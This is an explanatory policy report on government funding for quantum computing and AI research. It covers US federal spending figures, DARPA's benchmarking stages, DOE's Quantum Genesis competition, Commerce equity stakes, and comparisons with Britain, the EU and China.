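According to GAO, about $200 million a year, roughly a fifth of the total, goes to quantum computing. The rest pays for sensing, networking, the use of quantum methods in other sciences, and supporting technology, including refrigeration, electronics and post-quantum cryptography. A better refrigerator for superconducting qubits may count as supporting technology even if its main use is in quantum computers, so the $200 million probably understates federal spending on research that helps to build them.

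NSF planned to spend $230 million on quantum research in fiscal 2024, and Congress gave DOE $296 million for it in fiscal 2025. Together these are about half of the federal total. Much of the rest is presumably for defence. *Quantum Information Sciences Landscape of Federal Research and Policy Priorities* (2025), by the government relations firm Lewis-Burke, lists the Department of Defense, NSF and DOE as the three largest funders.

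*Public Law 119–74* (U.S. Congress, 2026) funds NSF, NIST and DOE for fiscal 2026. It became law on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year. DOE's quantum funding rose to $351 million, in line with the administration's request. NSF had requested $231 million, almost the same as in 2024, and warned that some of this might overlap with its other programmes.

A request for flat funding was favourable treatment that year, because the administration wanted to cut NSF's whole budget from $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). It is unclear how much of that NSF has given to quantum research.

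The US Department of Energy has requested $414 million for quantum work in fiscal 2027. Almost 90% of the requested increase would go to its computing research programme, which proposes to run competitions that reward companies for progress towards a scientifically useful quantum computer.

### Federal AI research

The official AI figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which also serves as the annual report that the 2020 AI Act requires. It has two sets of figures. One covers programmes that are mainly about AI, and the other covers the AI-related part of programmes on other subjects, such as robotics or data analysis. Adding them together gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

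| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Department of Defense, including DARPA | 806 | 855 | 636 |
| DOE, including nuclear weapons work | 468 | 646 | 531 |
| NIST | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| Others | 491 | 481 | 337 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The largest funder is the National Institutes of Health, which gets little attention in debates about AI policy. NIST, which the AI Action Plan relies on for testing and standards, gets just over 1% of the total.

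These sums do not match what Congress authorised in the 2020 Act. NSF's estimated spending for fiscal 2025 was below its ceiling of about $1.06 billion, and DOE's was about two and a half times its ceiling of $262 million. As with quantum research, scope explains part of the difference at DOE, since the crosscut includes work on nuclear weapons and the electricity grid that the Act's research programme was not designed to cover.

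The 2026 column shows the administration's request, although Congress had passed the appropriations law four months before the council published the column in May 2026. The council warned that the figures might not match final spending. The request would have cut federal AI research by a third, but Congress gave more than the administration wanted to all five agencies in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress also told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI. The final 2026 total is therefore likely to be well above $2.8 billion, and may be closer to the 2025 figure.

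### What counts as AI?

Most quantum research needs specialised equipment or theory, so an agency can usually identify it. AI is now a common tool in many fields, so an agency must decide when a project that uses it counts as AI research. If a team uses a standard model to sort images of tumours, for example, its grant could count as AI spending in full, in part or not at all.

The AI-related part of other programmes makes up about 44% of the 2025 total, which would be $2.4 billion instead of $4.2 billion without it. More than half of this part comes from NIH, which seems to estimate it by formula. NIH counted 40.3% of its spending on large-scale data as AI-related in 2024, in 2025 and in the 2026 request. Its shares for computing infrastructure and software hardly change either. A count of individual grants would almost certainly vary more from year to year.

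Agencies' own spending figures do not always match the crosscut. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives $769 million for AI in fiscal 2025, while the council's figures add up to $646 million. DOE includes purchases of commercial AI tools for its own staff, but most of the gap comes from its nuclear weapons agency, which is listed at $176 million in DOE's table and about $86 million in the council's. For NSF, Lewis-Burke reported that the 2026 request would hold AI funding flat, but the council's figures show a fall of about 40%.

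The NSA and IARPA both take part in the computing research programme behind the crosscut, but neither appears in the council's breakdown of spending. Their AI budgets are presumably classified. The crosscut also covers only research and development, so it would omit a finished AI system that the military buys for ordinary use. Total federal spending on AI is therefore higher than $4.2 billion, but public figures don't show by how much.

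Adding the quantum and AI totals could count some spending twice, because a project that uses AI to correct errors in a quantum computer could appear in both.

### DOE's $1.2 billion request

DOE's own tables are the best source for 2026 and 2027, because they separate what Congress has enacted from what the department wants:

| DOE research | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
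| Quantum | $296 million | $351 million | $414 million |
| AI | $769 million | $889 million | $1,969 million |
| AI, on a comparable basis | $652 million | $889 million | $769 million |

The last row leaves out two items that would distort the trend. DOE's agency for high-risk energy research spent $117.5 million on AI in 2025 but had not settled its figures for the later years. The administration also requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, mainly for supercomputers and the Genesis Mission. Without these two items, AI funding rose by more than a third in 2026, and the rest of the department would have had less for AI in 2027.

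Most of the $1.2 billion would also have come from other science. The administration wanted to cut DOE's Office of Science by $1.11 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Total funding for the offices under Darío Gil, the Genesis director, would have grown by only $116 million. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. The White House's proposal gives some support to the scientists who fear that Genesis will take money from their fields.

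Neither chamber has accepted this plan. The House bill would raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the request. The bill provides no money until both chambers agree on a final version and the president signs it.

### Public money beside private money

Neither crosscut counts private investment, so there is no official ratio of public to private money. Very roughly, companies and investors now put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI, much of it for data centres, and probably several billion into quantum technology. On those estimates, federal spending on AI research would be around 1% of private investment, while the government's $1 billion for quantum technology is a substantial share of the field's total funding.

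The 1% figure exaggerates the gap in AI research, because it includes spending on data centres that serve customers. But the gap is large even on a narrower comparison. The $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits that companies promised to the Genesis Mission is 2.7 times DOE's whole AI budget for fiscal 2026. Even if the credits are worth less than cash, DOE could not easily replace them.

A government that provides much of a field's money can influence its direction. If DOE funded error correction with neutral atoms, for example, students would train in it and suppliers would develop better lasers for it. A quantum start-up with few customers has a strong reason to meet the government's specifications, and direct awards to companies can strengthen this influence. The government can also do more harm in a small field, because backing the wrong design could draw scarce engineers away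 from a better one.

In AI, an extra $100 million would be a large increase for NIST but would hardly affect the plans of leading companies. To change how these companies develop their main products, the government would probably have to rely more on regulation, export controls or its own purchases than on research funding.

### Comparing countries

International rankings of quantum or AI spending often mix these different kinds of figure. The United States could be listed at $1.275 billion (the Act's ceilings), $4.1 billion (five years of recorded spending) or $1 billion (a single year of spending). A government that announced $5 billion over ten years would seem far ahead of a United States listed at $1.275 billion, even though it planned to spend only half as much per year.

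Countries also differ in what they include in their totals. One government may count defence research, university salaries and new buildings, while another counts only competitive grants. An announced total may include money that companies or regional governments are expected to contribute, or may repeat earlier promises. Some governments publish plans but little about what they later spend. Exchange rates also make comparison harder, because a dollar pays for more of a researcher's time in India than in California, while both countries may pay similar prices for an imported cryogenic refrigerator or AI chip.

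A fair comparison would use annual public spending on the same activities, adjusted for local wages and prices. The US budget crosscuts come fairly close to this for quantum research. For AI, a change in NIH's formula alone could move the US total by hundreds of millions of dollars, so small differences between countries mean very little.

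## How does the government pay companies to build quantum computers?

Most of the money in the federal quantum crosscut pays for research, and an ordinary grant covers a team's costs whether or not the experiment works. Three departments now also pay companies for progress towards a working machine. DARPA, part of the Department of Defense, pays companies to show that their designs are sound. The Department of Energy has launched a competition for a quantum computer that scientists can use in 2028. The Department of Commerce funds work on manufacturing problems and takes shares in the companies in return. Its planned awards total about $2 billion, roughly twice what the government spends on quantum research in a year.

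### DARPA's three stages

DARPA began its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) in July 2024 to find out whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. "Useful" here means that the value of the machine's calculations exceeds its cost. DARPA divides the work into three stages, with a higher limit on payments at each:

| Stage | Most a company can receive | What the company does | What DARPA checks |
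|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | Describes a complete machine | Whether the design has a plausible path to reality |
| B | $15 million | Writes a development plan, lists the risks and specifies prototypes that would reduce them | Whether the plan can meet its early milestones and the 2033 goal |
| C | $300 million | Works with a government test team | Whether the company can construct the machine as designed and operate it as intended |

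Stage A lasts six months and Stage B a year, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). Suppose a company wants to build a trapped-ion computer. In Stage A, it would explain how many ions it needs and how it would correct errors. Its Stage B plan might identify the lasers as the main risk and propose a small prototype to test them. In Stage C, the government team would examine the actual components, subsystems and algorithms. DARPA's Joe Altepeter said, according to Data Center Dynamics, that the team would do this "without slowing the companies down".

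Stage C tests whether a company could build the full machine, so a company might pass and still need a great deal of private money to build it.

Nearly 20 companies entered Stage A of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) in April 2025, and DARPA had moved 11 of them to Stage B by that November. Six of the 11 had their headquarters in Australia, Canada or Britain. By 8 October 2026, six companies were in the final stage: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had a head start because they were already in a pilot programme that DARPA expanded into QBI. Another seven companies were in Stage B, and two, including Google, were in Stage A. DARPA's list leaves out companies that have finished one stage and are waiting for their next contract, so a company's absence does not necessarily mean that its design failed.

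If all six finalists received the maximum, Stage C would cost $1.8 billion. The actual agreements may be much smaller. PsiQuantum (2026) says its July 2026 agreement with DARPA is worth $125 million.

DARPA says QBI is not a competition, and it is willing to pass several companies or none. It still thinks it "more likely than not" that at least one will build a useful machine by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles and one company's failure is weak evidence about another's chances. This estimate could be right even if each company will probably fail. If six companies each had an independent 11% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%.

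The companies' chances are unlikely to be fully independent, though. They all need error correction to work at a large scale, and most need investors to stay patient for years. They also face the same competition from ordinary computers. For example, if AI models became good enough at predicting how molecules behave, every quantum computer would be worth less, whatever its qubits were made of.

### Quantum Genesis and the 2028 machine

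DOE wants a quantum computer by 2028, five years before DARPA's target date, but for a different purpose. Darío Gil, who also directs the Genesis Mission, set out the goal in November 2025. In *Powering the Future of Quantum* (Gil, 2025), he wrote that today's machines can run thousands of operations in sequence and that he wanted one that could run millions. This computer would be a scientific instrument, like a telescope or a particle accelerator, so it would not have to earn back its cost.

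Executive Order 14413 then called for a DOE facility to house a quantum computer that is useful for science and "on a path towards economically significant applications" (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Launches 'Quantum Genesis' Initiative*). The 2028 date comes from Quantum Genesis, an initiative DOE announced the day after President Trump signed the order. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called the initiative "the first step" in carrying out the order.

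Quantum Genesis has three parts, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026). The DOE Q Competition is meant to produce the machines. A national user facility will give researchers access to several types of quantum computer connected to DOE's supercomputers. The third part funds research on applications in fields such as chemistry and plasma physics. If the facility follows DOE's usual rules, scientists who publish their results will use it for free, while companies that keep their results secret will pay the running costs.

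In June, Quantum Computing Report (2026) described DOE's early target as a machine with 150 to 250 logical qubits. The machine would have to perform 100,000 "hard" operations, presumably those most difficult to protect from errors, with an error rate of one in 100 million.

DOE opened the competition on 17 September, offering up to $215 million to domestic companies that reach set milestones (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). The final specification calls for at least 100 logical qubits by 2028, according to Marin Ivezic, who writes about quantum security (2026, *DOE $215M Q Competition*). That minimum is a third lower than it was in June. It is unclear whether DOE also relaxed the required error rate, which matters at least as much.

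To see why, assume that errors strike at random and that a single one ruins the calculation. If each operation fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* operations all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100,000 operations, this gives:

| Error rate per operation | Average number of errors | Chance of a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 90.5% |
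| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | About 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or effectively zero |

Good physical qubits make roughly one error in 1,000 operations without error correction. At that rate, repeating the calculation would not help, because no machine could make enough attempts. At one error in 100,000, a scientist who could recognise a correct answer would need only about three attempts on average. A machine with 100 logical qubits could therefore be useless or quite helpful for the same calculation, depending on its error rate.

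Quantinuum reported in August 2026 that its logical qubits had reached a fidelity of nearly 99.999%. If this applies to each operation, the error rate is slightly above one in 100,000, about 1,000 times the rate in DOE's early target.

DOE has also chosen eight scientific problems for judging the machines, but it published no benchmarks for them, according to *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* (Ivezic, 2026). For a chemistry problem, a benchmark might name a molecule, the accuracy required and the best result from an ordinary supercomputer. Without benchmarks, DOE and a company could disagree about whether a machine had succeeded, and outsiders would struggle to judge who was right.

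The prize money alone probably cannot pay for a machine. If five companies shared it equally, each would get $43 million, about a third of the value of PsiQuantum's latest DARPA agreement. The competition seems more likely to influence what companies build with money they already have.

### Money for shares

Commerce's scheme is the largest of the three. On 21 May 2026, the department signed letters of intent with nine companies for $2.013 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act. The Department of Commerce (2026) listed these awards, shown here beside each company's position in DARPA's programme:

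| Company | Planned award | Main purpose | DARPA stage, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | $1 billion | A factory for superconducting quantum wafers | C |
| GlobalFoundries | $375 million | A factory for chips for several types of qubit | Does not build quantum computers |
| Atom Computing | $100 million | Control of tens of thousands of neutral-atom qubits | C |
| PsiQuantum | $100 million | Optical switches, photon detectors and packaging | C |
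| Quantinuum | $100 million | Optical parts for trapped-ion machines | B |
| D-Wave | $100 million | Better superconducting qubits and packaging | Not listed |
| Infleqtion | $100 million | Lasers, readout and error correction for neutral atoms | Not listed |
| Rigetti | Up to $100 million | Smaller electronics and better refrigeration | Not listed |
| Diraq | Up to $38 million | Large, reliable arrays of silicon qubits | C |

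After a letter of intent, the Commerce Department examines the company and negotiates a final agreement. At signing, the company issues shares to the department and receives part of the cash. The department pays the rest as the company incurs eligible costs and makes technical progress.

Under the terms Infleqtion published, the company would issue $100 million of stock to the Commerce Department at a 15% discount to the market price. Commerce could use the closing price on the date of the letter or of the final agreement, whichever was lower. At a closing price of $10, Commerce would pay $8.50 a share and receive about 11.8 million shares, worth nearly $118 million. If the price had doubled to $20 by the final agreement, Commerce would still pay $8.50 a share, and its shares would be worth about $235 million.

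On 8 September, Commerce finalised awards of up to $100 million each with D-Wave, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti. According to the analysis of securities filings in *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026), D-Wave, Quantinuum and Rigetti each handed over shares worth the full $100 million at signing, although about half of their award money depends on milestones. PsiQuantum will add its own money to the project.

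The public descriptions give few details of the milestones. Rigetti (2026) lists three projects: shrinking the electronics that read its qubits, expanding its cooling capacity "by orders of magnitude" and making chips with more connections between qubits. eWeek's *US Puts Up to $300M Into Three Quantum Architectures* (2026) notes that the agreements with Rigetti, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum may contain performance targets that Commerce has not disclosed.

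D-Wave's goals are more specific. According to Quantum Computing Report, the award supports a machine with 10,000 physical qubits and 100 logical qubits that can run more than a million operations. That would be 100 physical qubits per logical qubit, well below the lowest figure GAO cites, which is 300. D-Wave will also develop a 100,000-qubit annealer, a more specialised machine that searches for good solutions to problems such as scheduling. The annealer's qubit count is not comparable with the first machine's, because an annealer cannot run the general programs that DOE and DARPA have in mind.

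The Commerce Department's stakes are all minority and non-controlling. Infleqtion expects the department to be a passive shareholder, which normally means not trying to influence management. Its stake in GlobalFoundries will be about 1%, according to the technology site Devtake. The government therefore shares in any rise in a company's value but should have little say in what the company builds.

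### Who loses if the machine does not work?

DARPA limits its losses by spending small sums first. If a design proves flawed in Stage A, the government loses at most $1 million. The risk grows in Stage C, where DARPA could spend $300 million on a company that never finishes its computer. But the company's investors would probably lose much more, since they pay for most of the construction.

DOE's competition puts more of the risk on the companies. A company that spends $80 million and misses its milestones would absorb the loss, while DOE would keep its money but have no machine. This protects taxpayers but favours companies that can afford to wait for payment, so a small company with a better design might not be able to enter.

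The risk to taxpayers in the Commerce scheme depends partly on the company's share price. If a company gives the government $100 million of shares, receives $50 million in cash and then misses every remaining milestone, taxpayers have paid $50 million for shares that were worth twice as much. They lose money only if the price falls by more than half. If the company goes bankrupt, they lose the whole $50 million. Existing shareholders also bear some of the risk, because the new shares reduce their stake whether or not the research succeeds.

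Share prices in quantum companies could well fall sharply. Fortune (2026) noted that D-Wave, Rigetti and two other quantum companies have market values in the billions of dollars that bear little relation to their modest revenues. The government could therefore lose more from a change in investors' mood than from a failed experiment.

### Is the government picking winners?

In response to this criticism, Commerce says it has spread the money across several types of qubit and aimed each award at a particular engineering problem. But $1.2 billion, or 60% of the total, would go to IBM, D-Wave and Rigetti, which all use superconducting qubits, and most of that would be for IBM's factory. If neutral atoms or photons turned out to work better, the factory would lose much of its value.

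DARPA and Commerce have also backed different companies. IonQ and Microsoft reached DARPA's final stage but were not among Commerce's nine. Commerce chose four companies that were not on DARPA's October list: D-Wave, Infleqtion, Rigetti and GlobalFoundries, which makes chips rather than quantum computers. The choices may differ for good reasons, since a company can have a valuable component without a convincing plan for a whole computer, and some companies may not have applied to both schemes. But Commerce signed its letters before DARPA had finished its checks, so it could not have relied fully on the government's most thorough assessment of the technology.

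The dispute over D-Wave's machines shows why independent testing would help. In April 2025 Kerrisdale Capital, an investment firm that was betting against D-Wave's shares, argued that there was "no proof" the machines solved complex problems faster than ordinary computers. Fortune reported that D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, has since pointed to a threefold rise in revenue and more than 100 paying customers. These figures show customer interest but don't settle whether the machines are faster.

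Some recipients may not have needed the money. Rigetti had $541.3 million in cash and investments and no debt before its final agreement, according to Quantum Computing Report, so it could probably have paid for the three projects itself. The best argument for the award is that it might get the work done sooner or keep it in the United States. Quantinuum (2026), for example, says its award will help it add two American suppliers. One of them, GlobalFoundries, is due to receive its own Commerce award.

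### Shareholder, buyer and judge

The federal government now has several roles that could conflict. Commerce owns shares in companies whose designs DARPA is testing. DOE may award some of the same companies prizes and later put their machines in its user facility. If DARPA concluded that PsiQuantum's design could not work, the government's own investment would lose value. Commerce also administers export controls, so it could have to decide whether a company it partly owns may sell a component abroad.

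The separation between departments offers some protection. DARPA does not hold the shares and promises "unbiased" verification. A passive shareholder also has less opportunity to steer a company towards a government contract. DOE and DARPA have agreed to coordinate their quantum work, which could help DOE use DARPA's tests instead of relying on the companies' claims. But all three departments answer to the same president, who has promised American leadership in quantum computing, so none of them has much reason to announce that a prominent company has failed.

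Personal connections raise a similar problem in such a small field. Gil was IBM's director of research before he joined DOE. Commerce, where he has no authority, chose IBM for the $1 billion award, but IBM would also be an obvious candidate for the DOE competition, which is part of an initiative Gil has championed. This is not evidence of favouritism, and his experience helps him judge what companies can build. But his past role at IBM makes it more important for DOE to say who picks the winners and whether he takes part in decisions about the company.

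The simplest safeguard would be to publish the tests. DARPA plans to share its results with other parts of the government, but outsiders mostly see only which companies advance. If DOE released benchmarks for its eight problems, independent scientists could check a winning machine's results without access to the company's trade secrets.

### Why 2028?

A machine delivered on time would arrive while President Trump was still in office, since his term ends in January 2029. This does not prove that politics determined the date, and Gil has said that many companies' own plans fit it. Some plans don't fit, including that of Quantinuum, which expects Apollo, its planned fully fault-tolerant computer, in 2029.

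Gil's main precedent is DOE's project to build supercomputers capable of a billion billion calculations a second. He says DOE set a target date of 2023 and finished early and under budget. A firm date can push suppliers and researchers to work on the same schedule. But the supercomputers used kinds of chip that manufacturers already knew how to make, whereas nobody has yet built a quantum computer with 100 good logical qubits.

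A fixed date also creates pressure to lower the standard. The reduction from 150 logical qubits to 100 may be a sensible response to what companies told DOE they could deliver, and a smaller machine with a very low error rate could do more science than a larger, less reliable one. But if DOE also accepted a much higher error rate, it could declare success in 2028 with a computer of little use to scientists.

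### Where advance market commitments might fit

Executive Order 14413 lets agencies consider advance market commitments for quantum components. Under such a commitment, the government would pay only once a product met the specification, so the supplier would bear almost all the technical risk. The government would not need to choose a supplier in advance or own shares in one.

Refrigerators are a good candidate for an advance purchase commitment. Suppose a manufacturer could develop a much more powerful model for $40 million but expected to sell only five. If the government promised to buy 20 at $4 million each, provided they reached a certain temperature and cooling power, the $80 million in sales might justify the investment, depending on how much each refrigerator cost to make. Lasers and photon detectors would also suit this approach, because engineers can measure their performance and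 several quantum companies could use them.

A commitment to buy a whole quantum computer would be harder to write because the government would have to decide years ahead what the machine must do. DOE changed its minimum size requirement within three months. The government could instead promise to buy computing time from any company whose machine passed a public test. This would avoid favouring one type of qubit, but it would require benchmarks that DOE has yet to publish.

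Suppliers would also have to trust the government to keep its purchase commitment, but most appropriations last only a year, while a new component may take several years to develop. Congress could solve this by setting the money aside at the start and keeping it available until a product qualified. A small company would still need cash to pay its engineers in the meantime, so a purchase commitment would probably work best alongside some up-front funding.

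## How do Britain, the European Union, China and India run theirs?

Britain, the European Union and India have each announced a multi-year budget for quantum technology. China has not published a reliable total, and the figures in Western reports are poorly supported. All four also have AI programmes that focus heavily on computing power. None of the four has a single body that controls all its quantum or AI funding, and even in China the provinces run rival programmes.

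### Britain's quantum programme

The British government set up its National Quantum Technologies Programme in 2013, and the first university hubs started work the following year. The programme rests on government strategies, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament, whereas the US initiative rests on a 2018 law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sets the policy, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, distributes much of the money. UKRI has made Charlotte Deane its "Senior Responsible Owner" for quantum, according to its *UK leads the world into the quantum age*.

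The 2023 National Quantum Strategy promised £2.5 billion over the ten years from 2024, as QCS Hub's *UK National Quantum Strategy published* reported. Later announcements are hard to add up:

- In June 2025, the government promised £670 million for quantum computing. This included a ten-year settlement for the National Quantum Computing Centre, according to NQCC's *UK government announces £670 m for quantum computing*.
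- In December 2025, UKRI allocated £1.013 billion to quantum technologies for 2026 to 2030 (Quantum Computing Report's *UKRI Commits Over £1 Billion ($1.34 Billion USD) to Quantum Technologies*).
- In March 2026, the government announced "up to £2 billion". Wired-Gov's *UK Government announces up to £2 billion for quantum technologies* (2026) shows that this figure includes the UKRI money from December.

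Adding the three sums gives almost £3.7 billion but counts at least £1 billion twice. The June money for computing probably overlaps with the March figure as well.

Britain gives universities grants through five research hubs. According to the UK National Quantum Technologies Programme's *Our programme*, the hub for sensing, imaging and timing brings together nine universities, the British Geological Survey and the National Physical Laboratory. Companies apply for funding to Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports business research. The March 2026 package added a procurement scheme, ProQure, meant to help quantum computing companies grow by making the government a customer.

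Britain's goals are also firmer than those in the US quantum law. The government followed its strategy with five missions, and Converge Digest's *UK outlines five quantum missions* gives the wording of the first three. One calls for Britain to have quantum computers by 2035 that can run a trillion operations without error. This is demanding, because even one error per trillion operations would be a rate 10,000 times lower than the US Department of Energy's early target for 2028.

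It will be harder to judge whether the other two missions have been met. One is for Britain to have "the world's most advanced quantum network" by 2035, which depends on what other countries build. The other is for every National Health Service trust to "benefit from" quantum sensors by 2030, but a trust could arguably benefit from a single scanner at a neighbouring hospital. An annex to the strategy sets some simpler targets for 2033, such as funding another 1,000 postgraduate students. The UK government has supported more than 470 since 2014.

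### What the British evaluators found

Britain has published a more thorough evaluation of at least one part of its quantum programme than the other three have of theirs. *Impact Evaluation of ISCF Quantum Technologies* (Glass, Knee and colleagues, 2025) examines a £173 million fund that supported 136 projects, nearly all led by small or medium-sized companies. Innovate UK ran the fund from 2018 to 2025 and commissioned the evaluation from the consultancy Technopolis.

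The evaluators compared organisations that won funding with those that applied and failed. They surveyed 90 companies, of which 64 had won funding, and 18 academic applicants. They also used company accounts, investment databases, 21 interviews and 16 case studies. These are some of the results for companies:

| Measure | Funded | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment raised, 2018 to 2024 | £903 million in 67 rounds | £97 million in 13 rounds |
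| Share with at least one recorded investment round | 26% | 15% |
| Average rise in annual revenue | £4 million | £1.2 million |
| Median turnover | £0 | £0 |
| Average change in staff, from the survey | +67 | −3 |
| Average change in staff, from company records | +63 | +39 |
| Median change in staff, from company records | +14 | +6 |

The funded companies did better on almost every measure, but this does not show how much of the difference the grants caused. Innovate UK chose what it considered the best proposals, and the winners were more likely to apply for patents even before they got the money. Investors may have liked the same companies for the same reasons. The typical company in both groups had no turnover, so a few very successful companies also pull up the averages.

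The difference in staff numbers depends heavily on the data used. In the survey, funded companies did better than rejected ones by an average of 70 employees. In company records, the average gap was 24 and the gap between the medians was eight. The survey covered only 26 rejected companies, so the records are probably a better guide.

Of the 262 applications, 183 were good enough to fund, but 47 of those missed out because the money ran short. A fairer comparison might have been possible between these 47 and the weakest winners. It would have removed much of the difference in quality, though the group is small.

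Glass and colleagues are more convincing on what happened inside the projects. Companies put in £70 million, or about 41p for each pound of public money. Almost every project moved its technology closer to use, by an average of 2.3 steps on the nine-step technology readiness scale. The evaluators also found that only 36% of British quantum companies make components, compared with 55% in Germany, a gap that more research grants might not fill.

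Other parts of the programme have separate evaluations. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) published an evaluation of its own quantum work in October 2025, and UKRI (2025) sought a contractor to assess the university hubs. This lets evaluators look closely at each part, but nobody seems to have evaluated the £2.5 billion strategy as a whole.

### Britain's AI plan

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the British government, came out in January 2025 with 50 recommendations. The department that handles quantum policy is also in charge of the plan. The government set aside £2 billion for it in the 2025 spending review.

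Much of the plan concerns computing power. The government wants to expand its AI Research Resource, the British counterpart of NAIRR, twentyfold by 2030. The resource is built around publicly funded supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, on which researchers apply for time, whereas NAIRR uses donated computing. The government also offers "AI Growth Zones", where developers of private data centres are supposed to get planning permission and electricity connections faster. A Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies.

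The department reports on its own progress on the plan, and the National Audit Office, which audits spending for Parliament, can choose to investigate. The plan did not include an independent evaluator like the one Innovate UK hired for quantum technology.

### The European Union's quantum programme

The EU's Quantum Flagship, launched in 2018, has a budget of €1 billion over ten years. Before the launch, the EU had already spent about €550 million on quantum research over more than 20 years, according to the National Academies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, invites proposals, and groups of universities, institutes and companies from several countries compete for grants.

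Most public money for quantum technology in Europe comes from national governments. Together with the EU, they committed more than €11 billion over five years, including nearly €2 billion from the EU, according to Design & Reuse's *Europe prepares its Quantum Act* (2025). The Commission therefore controls less than a fifth of the total. If France and Germany both back the same type of qubit, the Commission can try to persuade them to divide the work but cannot make them.

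In July 2025, the European Commission published a strategy to make Europe a world leader in quantum technology by 2030. The Commission plans six pilot lines, where companies can try out manufacturing methods, and a design facility. A Quantum Act is supposed to follow. The European Parliament's *Quantum Act* page says the act should coordinate research investment across member states, strengthen manufacturing and make supply chains more secure. The Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* describes the act as a likely EU regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

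The proposal for the EU Quantum Act is late. The Parliament's page gives the second quarter of 2026 as the planned date, but in September 2026 a Commission official said the proposal could come later in the year or slip into 2027 (Tar, 2026, *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up*). The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which often takes more than a year.

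### What EU auditors found on AI

The EU's AI programme dates from a 2018 plan that the Commission agreed with member states and updated in 2021. According to the European Court of Auditors (2024), public and private investment together was meant to reach €20 billion over 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year for the next decade. The Commission's own share was €1.5 billion for the first period and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

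The auditors looked at the Commission's work from 2018 to 2023, including its coordination of national plans and the research it funded, according to Pingen (2024), in *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*. They found that the EU had underspent on AI by €600 million, because Horizon Europe, its main research programme, started late in 2021. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reported several other problems:

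- The Commission had no accurate overview of the AI projects that the EU was funding.
- It did not check properly what happened to projects after they ended.
- Too many departments and agencies shared responsibility for AI policy.

The missing overview is probably the most serious of these. Without it, the Commission could not know whether two departments were paying for the same work, and would struggle to tell which projects had led to products. The headline target of €20 billion a year has a similar weakness, because most of the money was supposed to come from companies and national governments. The EU could miss the target even if the Commission did everything it promised, or meet it even if the Commission did little.

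The member states responded in the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the Special Report No. 08/2024* (2024). They agreed that research projects needed measurable targets, but added that these should not create extra work for funding recipients or national governments. It will be hard to satisfy both demands, since somebody has to collect the data.

Since the audit, the EU has focused more on computing. By October 2025, it had selected 19 "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with technical help for start-ups and researchers. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, participating countries and private members, manages them, and the host countries share the cost. A start-up can apply for computing time, much as an American researcher would apply to NAIRR. In 2025 the Commission also announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for a few much larger "gigafactories".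 This total depends mostly on private investors, which was also the problem with the target the auditors examined.

### How China organises quantum research

China's leaders set priorities for quantum technology in the country's five-year plans. The current plan, for 2026 to 2030, lists it second among eight frontier technologies (Cheung, 2026, *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs*). The previous plan also put quantum information second, behind AI, according to MERICS (2024), a German research institute that studies China. Ministries issue more detailed instructions. In January 2024, the industry ministry and six others named three approved types of quantum computer: superconducting, photonic and trapped-ion. The list left out neutral atoms, which DARPA and the Department of Commerce have backed.

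The main research centre is a national laboratory in Hefei led by the physicist Pan Jianwei. It began in 2017 with an investment of 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion, but MERICS found no public information on the laboratory's annual budget. Much ordinary research money comes from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which supported about half of the country's quantum papers from 2011 to 2020, according to a study by the American research organisation RAND (2022).

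RAND also measured how concentrated research funding is by squaring each funder's share of papers and adding up the results. Four equal funders would score 0.25. China scored 0.273, equivalent to fewer than four equal funders, while the United States scored 0.141, equivalent to about seven. An American physicist turned down by one agency therefore has more alternatives to apply to.

The Chinese system looks less centralised once companies are involved. At least 12 provincial governments have quantum plans. Wuhan offers up to 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) per project, Beijing's city government has a 500 million yuan fund, and Anhui province, which includes Hefei, wants 3,000 practical uses of quantum technology by 2030. Cheung thinks the national market is too small for 12 separate clusters and that the rivalry may lead to duplication and incompatible standards. The rivalry can also correct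 the central government's mistakes. Neutral-atom computers were not on the 2024 list, but Wuhan is becoming a base for them, according to Ivezic in PostQuantum's *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify*.

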